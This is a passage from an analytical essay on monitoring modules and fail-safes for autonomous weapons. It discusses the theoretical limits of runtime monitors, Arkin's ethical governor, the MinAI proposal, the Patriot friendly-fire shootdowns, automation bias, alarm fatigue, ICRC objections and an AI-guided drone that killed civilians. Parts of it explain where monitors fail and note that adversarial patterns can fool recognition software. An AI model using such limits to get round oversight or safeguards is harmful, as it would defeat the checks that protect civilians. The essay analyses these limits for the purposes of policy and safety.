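| Situation | Can a monitor detect it? | Is there a safe recovery? | Automatic fire? |
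|---|---|---|---|
| The gun swings towards the runway | Yes, from the barrel angle | Yes, hold fire until it points elsewhere | Allowed |
| Ice builds up on the radar | Yes, when radar and camera disagree | Yes, use the camera and a second radar | Allowed |
| Children fly kites near the base | Not reliably | Yes, hold fire if no attack is under way | Forbidden |
| Decoys arrive in the middle of a mass attack | Sometimes | No, because real drones get through if the gun stops | Forbidden |

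The last row is awkward for supporters of automatic intervention, because a strict reading of the rule would forbid automatic fire when the crew needs it. An army could build a better recovery, such as a second battery with independent sensors, or accept the gap. A separate calculation is needed to determine when accepting it does more good than harm.

According to the Lieber Institute, developers have built runtime assurance frameworks aligned with the aviation standard F3269-21 into combat software. Alignment is weaker than certification, and the standard does not specify which targets a weapon may attack.

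### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A given type of monitor cannot enforce every rule, however well engineers build it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, rules requiring that nothing bad ever happens.

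The proof starts from the fact that the monitor can inspect only the run in progress, so the rule it enforces must apply to each run by itself. This excludes an important part of the US directive, the requirement of a low probability of failure. That probability is a property of many engagements taken together, and no monitor can enforce it by inspecting one of them.

The monitor also can't look into the future. If it let a violation pass in the hope that later steps would put things right, the program might stop before they did. The rule therefore has to be one that nothing can repair once a run has broken it. Write τ for the run so far and σ for any way in which it might continue. Then

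if τ breaks the rule, τ followed by σ breaks it too.

Finally, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

A module that can only halt the gun can't even enforce every safety property. Suppose a rule requires the battery to respond to an attack within 4 seconds. This is a safety property because something definitely bad has happened once 4 seconds pass without a response, but halting the gun can't stop the time from passing. Schneider uses this kind of deadline to show that a monitor also needs enough control over what it watches. The module can't make anyone defend the base, but it can satisfy every enforceable rule by halting the gun on the first day and never letting it fire. The directive rules out this solution because it does not count a weapon that never engages as safe.

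Other monitors can do more than halt. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed edit automata, which can suppress an action or insert one of their own. Such a monitor can hold back a series of suspicious actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect, then release them all if the series turns out to be legal. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique enforces every reasonable safety property and some rules that a halting monitor can't enforce. A Simplex switch similarly suppresses one command and inserts another.

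The rule "never engage a protected site" is a safety property, since nothing the weapon does after striking a hospital can undo the harm, and a monitor can enforce it by halting the weapon before it fires. The difficulty is translating the rule into something a computer can check. A computer can check "never fire at coordinates on this list", but the list may omit a hospital that opened last week. Schneider warns about the same gap in software, where a rule against sending messages fails if the programmer overlooks one of the ways to send them. Events outside the monitor's control can also defeat the rule, as when an ambulance drives into the path of a shell already in the air.

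If the rule "always confirm before engaging" means that no shot may come before an approval, it is another safety property. A halting monitor can enforce it only by shutting the gun down at the first unapproved command. An edit monitor can hold the command, ask the crew for approval and release the command when the approval arrives, so the gun stays in service.

The rule may instead mean that every proposed target must eventually be approved or refused. A halting monitor can't enforce this once a proposal has gone out, because shutting the system down leaves the proposal unanswered. An edit monitor could insert a refusal when nobody replies. But Ligatti and colleagues show that a guarantee that every opened item will be closed holds only if one item is open at a time. In a mass attack, new proposals keep arriving before the crew has dealt with the old ones, so there may never be a moment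 when every proposal has an answer. The designer would need a stricter rule, such as automatic refusal after 10 seconds, and would lose some shots that the crew would have approved.

Ligatti and colleagues also list limits that matter for weapons. A monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it, and it can't see the effect of a shell before deciding whether to fire it. The effect of some actions also depends on when they happen. If the crew takes 3 seconds to approve a shot at a drone flying at 30 metres per second, the drone has moved 90 metres, and the monitor must send a newly aimed command instead of the one it held. A monitor also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. Designers can use this limit as a safeguard by giving the crew a key that the monitor lacks, so that software can request approval but can't forge it.

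### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a monitor that would enforce the laws of war as a whole. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) designed and demonstrated a prototype, called the governor, that can restrict a robot's lethal actions. It tests each attack proposed by the robot's tactical software against explicit logical rules, including proportionality, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

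Humans can override the governor's refusal. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that a companion program, the responsibility advisor, would show the operator why the robot was refusing to engage. Two people would then have to sign off before the robot could use the weapon, and military lawyers would receive a message so that they could review the case. Arkin hoped this would discourage illegal attacks. If an override was wrong, the names of the two people who approved it would be on record. Overriding a wrong refusal would take time, so the design suits a strike that can wait better than a battery under attack.

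Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the governor, and said he got little or no feedback after handing in such projects. He later told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, object that the governor is designed to do too much. Working out everything that is ethically permissible takes complicated logic and a wide range of inputs, and they argue that each addition creates another opportunity for a fatal error, particularly where interests conflict. Proportionality is the clearest case, because the governor's programmers would have to choose a threshold that the law does not specify.

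Like the rules in Kwik and colleagues' design, the governor needs its own evidence about a vehicle to detect that the recognition software has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier.

### MinAI, which would block only a few kinds of attack

Galliott and Scholz propose a much smaller module instead, called MinAI (minimally-just autonomy using artificial intelligence). People choose the target in the usual way. The weapon then checks for a short list of things and people that nobody may attack: protective symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals, and people who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. If one of them appears unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon does not carry out its order, switches to a fail-safe and logs what it did.

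The word "unexpectedly" matters because MinAI reacts only to what planners didn't know. If they already know that a marked ambulance is parked near the target, they have to weigh that themselves, and MinAI does not overrule them. Because MinAI modifies the weapon, Galliott and Scholz accept that it needs a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful.

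An obvious objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a crime under the law of war, and that the attacker could find false markings by checking marked sites against the Red Cross's records. This reply is reasonable for a building that has stood there for months, but much weaker for a truck painted that morning, when the missile has seconds left.

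Another objection is that an enemy might fool the recognition software with patterns that people would not notice. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which one team disguised stop signs so that a classifier read every one as a 45-mile-an-hour sign. Another team found that a detector, which must first locate the sign in a scene, recognised the same signs every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that works from every angle and distance, though they ask for more research. Researchers have since fooled detectors as well, which weakens this reply.

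The best argument for MinAI is that it can only stop attacks. If an enemy hides a real red cross from the software, the weapon does what it would have done without MinAI. If an enemy displays a false one, the attacker loses a strike. Neither error makes the weapon attack a hospital it would otherwise have left alone. MinAI could still cause harm in two ways. A diverted bomb has to land somewhere, so the fail-safe needs a safe place within reach. Commanders may also come to rely on the module, as a crew may rely on a silent monitor, and check their targets less carefully.

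The narrow list also leaves a good deal out. Galliott and Scholz say AI in weapons might prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. But a train carries no protective symbol, so MinAI would miss it, like the unmarked bus, unless somebody added such vehicles to the list. Surrender is on the list but hard to recognise. The law protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, for example by raising both arms, and software would have to tell that gesture from someone about to throw a grenade. Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that some of these constraints are harder than others. The case for MinAI is therefore strongest for the check against symbols and known locations, which is also the part closest to a simple safety property.

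### Fail-safes that the law already requires

International law has long required some weapons to disable themselves without an order. Under the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their mark, anchored contact mines as soon as they break loose, and drifting contact mines within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, sets numerical limits based on the same idea. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

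If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the treaty allows at most 1,000 to survive the first month and at most 10 to be live after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup must work in 99% of the remaining mines. The treaty thus allows for some failures of the main mechanism and requires a simpler one behind it, much as Simplex does. Testers can also check mines against these limits, whereas the US directive's wording about minimising failures gives them no figure to test against.

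These rules are a good answer to the view that a weapon should never override its orders, but they are weaker support for a module that judges targets. A timer, a broken cable or a missed target sets off the fail-safe, and none of these requires software to decide whether a vehicle is civilian. Making a spent torpedo harmless also leaves its owner almost no worse off, since the torpedo no longer protects anyone, but people may die if a gun stops firing in the middle of an attack.

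The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Schiff introduced in June, covers weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets. A weapon that could not complete an engagement within its limits on time, area and targets would have to stop the engagement until the operator and commander had evaluated the problem. Unlike the directive, the bill would always make the weapon stop first. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications would also have to be unable to select and engage targets that no authorised operator had chosen.

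Another bill in the U.S. Congress instead calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control of a weapon under jamming, spoofing or other attack, where the weapon's design makes that appropriate. These mechanisms work only if a person can still reach the weapon and has enough time to take over.

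## The case for warning a person who then decides

An alarm signals to the crew only that something may be wrong. The right response depends on information the monitor may lack, such as whether an attack is under way, what lies behind the target and how much the target matters. Weighing these factors takes judgement, as proportionality does, so people who hold the middle position want the module to leave the decision to a responsible human. Somebody also has to answer for the result. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects cyberattacks on drones, points out that such software has no legal or moral accountability and that its operators bear full responsibility.

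Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for this position from experience. In Afghanistan in August 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos writes that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that it should inform the decision, not make it. The story is better evidence for warnings than for human judgement, since a human made the mistake. Ramos also limits the argument to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. An air base's gun battery may fall under that exception, and its crew has much less time to decide.

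### A budget of 12 seconds

Suppose the air base also has interceptor missiles, and a cruise missile is heading for the base at 300 metres per second. The software first classifies it at a distance of 6 kilometres. Write d for that distance, v for the speed and L for the latest moment, in seconds before impact, at which the interceptor can launch. The time left for people is

T = d/v − L.

Here d/v is 20 seconds. If the interceptor must launch 8 seconds before impact, T is 12 seconds, which must cover the alarm, the crew's understanding of it and their decision. With the same L, a drone flying at 30 metres per second would leave 192 seconds, and a missile at 600 metres per second would leave 2 seconds.

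A crew might spend the 12 seconds as follows. The monitor needs 2 seconds of data to raise an alarm. A crew member then takes 2 seconds to notice it and look, 5 to understand it, and 2 to choose and press a button. The total is 11 seconds, which leaves 1 to spare. If two alarms arrive together, the same person needs another 9 seconds for the second one and finishes at 20 seconds, when the missile hits.

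A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after an expected light comes on, so nearly all of the response time is spent understanding the situation. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants heard an alarm, watched the flight for 10 more seconds and then had up to 7 seconds to choose among six actions. The researchers set these limits, which are not measured reaction times, but the total of 17 seconds is 5 more than the battery's crew would have.

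Real crews can be far slower. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. One crew ejected before the missile hit their jet, and the other missile narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, even though a voice on the radio had said "Stop shooting at us". That is about 25 times as long as the fictional crew had, although the delay reflects confusion among several teams, not the reaction time of one prepared operator.

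The investigators also found that the ship's crew wrongly believed that two systems were working properly: the data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Both had been failing for weeks. A monitor could have reported such failures hours before any target appeared, when the crew had time to think. The 12-second limit applies to alarms about a particular target, not to warnings that the equipment or its data are unreliable.

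Planned strikes also leave more time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that in the war against Iran, the American Maven software reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. If the target is a building, the hurry is mostly a choice, and the commander can spend some of the saved time checking an alarm.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

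Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it has many more chances to mistake one object for another, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

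That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles that were too fast for manual control. According to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US Defense Department account, computers directed the batteries' fire early in the air war, and the batteries reacted to false targets. Units later switched to a manual mode so that operators could decide when to fire. Hawley recalls that the Army still came out of the war trusting the automatic mode too much. His 1992 paper warning about this had no effect.

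On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

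The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes:

- The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit did not show.
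- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. If the inquiry's figure is right, the crew had five times as long as the fictional crew and still shot down a friendly aircraft. More time would help only a crew that used it to question the label. This crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified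 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command found no negligence. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. Two days after the shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery without hurting anyone.

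Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any shot. This precaution failed on 2 April. By Hawley's account, radio interference produced a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

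The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch. Unlike in Hawley's account, the officers meant to fire. In both accounts, people made the final decision based on false information. If the radars were interfering with each other, the second battery's report did not confirm the first, because both had the same cause.

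### What the Army changed, and what kept going wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them did damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The radars of the 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The American units fired in 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly jets.

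The Board blamed weak links between air defence systems, a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks, and poor IFF performance, which exercises had already revealed. It recommended giving operators more control.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That left too little time to stop most ballistic missiles, although no more arrived. The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees how to question the software's labels. It did not lengthen training substantially, and Hawley writes that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

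The Army had recognised that two people in a van could no longer handle the task, so in 2006 it also tested a larger command post. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The test unit's training had gone badly, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-trained crew would have done with the new post.

Hawley's conclusion is more pessimistic than the Board's. People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and the general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This counts against unaided human supervision, but in neither shootdown did the crew have a monitor to warn them that a label was doubtful. Before the Tornado appeared, such a monitor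 could have alerted the crew that the battery lacked a set of friendly codes.

### Too much trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow bad advice, as the Tornado's attackers did, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. A monitor is meant to reduce the first error, but a crew that relies on it to raise an alarm may make the second more often.

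Kahn and colleagues studied this bias in cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed the experiment. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task earlier.

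The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm matched its reliability better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a crew under attack would behave, because the cadets were answering a survey in which mistakes could not kill anyone, and most of them had no command experience.

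Other research suggests that the setting matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. All four of the others used experts doing their own kind of work. The Patriot crews were also doing their own work, but they had learned to trust the system without question. Expertise probably helps only if it includes being able to tell when the system is wrong.

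A more accurate monitor will not solve the problem by itself. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also warn against the opposite mistake, rejecting good information from a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

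### Alarms that people stop heeding

Alarm fatigue sets in when people learn from false or unimportant alarms to ignore the rest. In the invented trial of the gun battery, the monitor raised 239 alarms in a month, about eight a day, and five out of six were false. A crew member who dismissed every alarm would be right five times out of six, which would seem to confirm the habit, but would also dismiss all 40 real failures.

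The evidence from warships comes from accident investigations, which can't separate alarm fatigue from other causes. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* reports that operators regularly ignored fault notifications because the displays were crowded and hard to interpret. The bridge crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the navigation system.

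People don't always learn to ignore false warnings. CBS-11 (2004), an American television station, reported that hundreds of false missile tracks had appeared during the 2003 war, yet Patriot crews still fired at tracks that were wrong. Someone who ignores a real missile may die, so believing the screen looks safer. Crews who heed a warning that a track may not be a missile take that risk, and they may need a better reason to act on it than on an alarm to shoot.

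### Fewer alarms, and reasons for them

One remedy is to grade the alarms. Suppose 30 of the battery's 239 monthly alarms concern tracks that the guns are about to fire at. If only those sound a horn and the rest go into a list, the crew hears one a day instead of eight. But if the classifier labels an attacking drone a bird, the alarm about it would go into the list, because the guns are not about to fire at it. The horn would also have to sound for doubtful objects heading for the base. The McCain collision supports clearer displays, but it doesn't show whether graded alarms would have made the ship's crew respond.

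Another proposal is to show the reason for an alarm. If the alarm reads "No IFF reply, but this month's friendly codes are missing" instead of "Low confidence", the crew can see why silence is poor evidence that the aircraft is hostile, and what to check. The Army's decision to teach Patriot trainees to question the system's labels rests on the same idea. That training has not been enough to prevent errors like those of 2003, which Hawley reports still occur in tests, particularly when events depart from the script.

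Some researchers would also make people pause before they accept a machine's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* describes these pauses, called cognitive forcing functions, as a proposed way to make people think about an explanation, and also mentions tutorials that show users where an AI fails. A pause might have saved the Tornado, but a 3-second pause would take a quarter of the fictional crew's available time, and they have only 1 second to spare.

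The monitor can also take longer to give a more accurate warning. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) included this tradeoff in a simulated drone-targeting task. Participants received either an instant cue that was right 78% of the time or a cue that was right 90% of the time but arrived roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later. To wait that long, the battery's crew would have to give up the spare second and some of the time they need to understand the alarm.

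### When nobody answers

A module that waits for an operator's answer needs a rule for whether the weapon continues or stops if none comes. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) discusses the US directive's choice between asking the operator and ending the engagement, which was already in the 2012 version.

When nobody answers an alarm, the warning module works like one of its two alternatives, depending on the default. If the battery fires by default, the alarm has no more effect than an entry in a passive monitor's log. If it holds fire by default, the module has stopped the weapon automatically. How often this happens depends on the workload. The crew member who needs 9 seconds per alarm can deal with only one simultaneous alarm before the launch deadline, so the default applies to one alarm out of two, or nine out of ten.

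Even when an operator responds, the response may not be a considered decision. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator who presses the approval button by reflex exercises little, if any, judgement. If a crew always accepts the system's recommendation, acceptance is in effect the default, even if the designer chose a different one.

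The crew also has to know which default is in force. According to Hawley, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 either did not know or had forgotten that this would switch the default from holding fire to firing.

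## The case that monitoring is not enough, and the case that it costs too much

Some people would not rely on the module at all, for opposite reasons. Humanitarian organisations that want to ban or strictly limit autonomous weapons argue that these weapons lack human judgement and that no module can supply it. People who put speed and price first see the module as another source of delay or expense.

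### Judgements that nobody can write down

A monitor has to compare the pipeline's output with something, such as a rule, a second sensor or a list of hospitals. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, doubts that anyone can write down what a monitor would need for the hardest legal questions. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that deciding whether a person is protected requires assessments that "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae".

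One of its examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian loses protection from attack during the theft if the motive is to help the enemy, but not if it is to make money, and a camera would show the same thing in both cases. Surrender is also ambiguous. Canada and the United States treat a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender, so a monitor that recognised every white flag would still be unable to determine what the flag meant.

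An object's legal status can change without its appearance changing. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN treaty talks, describes a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to purely civilian use before the strike. A better sensor might reveal that a supposed troop carrier is a bus, but in this case the pipeline and the monitor could both identify the bus correctly and the weapon would still hit a civilian object.

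The user of an autonomous weapon also doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when. The ICRC concludes that before activating the weapon, commanders must judge whether every strike it might make, anywhere and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. To make this manageable, the ICRC would limit where and how long such weapons operate, keep them away from civilians, and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's Gisel stressed to reporters that the organization does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The fictional gun battery would probably be allowed under these rules if the base kept civil aircraft out of range, because the battery stays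 in one place, fires at attacking drones and has a crew to supervise it.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues more broadly that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes distinctively human judgement, and that machines are unlikely ever to do this adequately in situations nobody anticipated.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that the module only has to check whether the conditions under which a commander judged an attack lawful still hold, not judge lawfulness itself. Suppose a commander approves attacks on tanks in a valley for two hours, after confirming that civilians have left. The module could stop the weapon at the edge of the valley, when the two hours are up, or as soon as it detects a vehicle that isn't a tank. It could also block attacks on all buses, since it couldn't determine whether a particular bus had returned to civilian use.

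The ICRC wants much of this too. For the weapons it would allow, it asks for effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. But it objects to using a module as a substitute for limits on targets and locations. The supporters' reply is good for weapons that attack ships or missiles but weak for weapons that target people, because a module that stopped such a weapon whenever a person might be wounded or surrendering would rarely let it fire.

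### What a log does for the dead

A log helps the first victim even less, because investigators read it after the strike. The ICRC thinks some of the most effective weapons treaties were those states adopted before a weapon came into wide use, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because they prevented suffering instead of responding to it.

Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone will be held responsible, even after the event. It sees obstacles to convicting operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they could not understand, and to suing the programmers. A log might show that a neural network gave a bus a score of 0.93 as a troop carrier, but not why. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, proposes a legal requirement for systems that people can explain. According to its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*,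 this would prohibit some systems and make it easier to hold people to account for using the rest.

This argument underrates logs, because investigators often don't need to explain the software to find out who was careless. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown identified missing codes and overly broad classification criteria, and neither finding required looking inside a neural network. A log could similarly show who activated a weapon, where, and after which warnings. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for forensic investigations that could establish whether someone used a weapon against civilians intentionally or negligently. A log can also prevent later deaths if it shows that a model confuses buses with troop carriers and the army then withdraws the model.

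The two camps disagree most clearly about weapons that keep learning after deployment. Ayeza Areej, in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, points out that a certificate means less as the weapon's behaviour changes, and recommends continuous monitoring with a reliable way to intervene. The ICRC would forbid some of the weapons Areej would monitor, because it considers weapons whose functioning can change during an attack likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them illegal already.

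### Whether safeguards make the weapons respectable

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that clear prohibitions are easier to enforce and create a strong stigma, which can influence even governments that never sign the treaty. Critics of monitoring can add that, if stigma restrains governments, a certified monitor and a sealed log may weaken it, because a government can point to them as proof that its weapon is responsible before anyone has shown that the monitor and log work.

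The history of landmines is a partial test of whether technical safeguards stand in the way of a ban. The 1996 protocol on self-destructing mines was a safeguard of this kind, and the ICRC notes that states went on from such restrictions to a full ban on anti-personnel mines. They agreed on the ban in 1997, so the protocol didn't prevent it. But the United States, Russia and China accepted the protocol and never joined the ban. It is unclear whether the protocol gave them an excuse to stay out or was the most they would ever have accepted.

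The critics also ask for safeguards. Human Rights Watch lists an operator's ability to intervene among the requirements for human control. Its deputy director for arms, Verity Coyle, told Common Dreams that the United States should have guardrails to assess proportionality and guarantee the distinction between civilians and combatants. A monitor could be one of those guardrails, as long as nobody treats it as a reason to drop the limits.

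### The price of a module

The Pentagon declared in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It ordered officials to remove "blockers" in testing, certification and other areas, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release.

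The strategy doesn't discuss runtime monitors, but it would affect them. The US directive requires a monitoring regime, but this requirement is department policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive it. A monitor tuned to one model's typical mistakes could also be out of date a month later.

Supporters can answer that faster updates make monitoring more useful, because engineers have less time to find problems beforehand. They can add that a Simplex design keeps its safety proof through every update. The strategy also requires modular systems with documented interfaces so that other companies can connect their own components, and an independent monitor could use the same interfaces.

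Price matters most for the cheapest weapons. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes how Ukraine turned commercial drones worth a few hundred dollars each into weapons, in designs that aim for high lethality per cost. Write c for the price of a drone and m for the price of a module. On a fixed budget, the share of drones an army gives up to pay for modules is

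m / (c + m).

Suppose a drone costs $500. If the module needs its own Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI whose cheapest version costs $249, the army gets a third fewer drones for the same money. If a $25 chip is enough, it gets about 5% fewer. The $25 chip could check position, speed and time, but a second check of camera images might need the larger computer. Engineers could also run the checks on the computer the drone already has, at almost no cost, but the monitor would then fail whenever that computer did.

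A simple monitor uses little power. If a drone draws 150 watts, a monitor that draws 1.5 watts, like the NASA prototype, would shorten its flight by about 1%. Weight is a more serious objection, since each gram of module replaces a gram of battery or explosive. Delay also matters, although a check that takes a tenth of a second is less of a problem than one that adds months to a weapon's approval. A receiver for a remote stop signal would add a point of attack, because an enemy who broke its code could disarm the drones in flight.

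Drone makers have explained why they want decisions made on board. Karmin, a developer quoted by IEEE Spectrum, said a drone that loses satellite navigation to jamming can either return home or fly on until it regains the signal. The Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described ten "Terminator" drones that lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. These statements are good evidence that jamming pushes developers toward onboard decisions, but they don't show that a monitor would be too expensive. The drone Karmin described already has a simple monitor, since it detects a failure and chooses a fallback.

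The cost argument is much weaker for an air base's gun battery or an uncrewed jet, where a $249 computer is a trivial expense. The ICRC also argues that clear rules would save developers money by sparing them redesigns. This is plausible for a weapon that takes years to develop, but less so for a drone whose makers change the design every few weeks.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and left its software to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone never got that far because it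 failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and blew up near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that no human was steering. The drones that struck the city carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The data were not encrypted, so they could view the terrain images used for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of modules from two recovered drones showed its product. All the wreckage came from one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show the remains of the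 drone that killed the three. Even so, the missing antennas and the target code together make a strong case that no human was steering.

A monitor on the targeting software probably would not have raised an alarm. If the software selected propane tanks, it was doing what its owners had trained it to do, which engineers would not call a failure. Hitting the wall was a failure, and a system like Auto GCAS might have prevented it, but the drone would then have flown on to a petrol station. This supports the critics, since a module owned by the attacker will not flag the attacker's choice of target. It also shows a limit of the critics' own remedy, because the law already forbids attacks on civilian objects.

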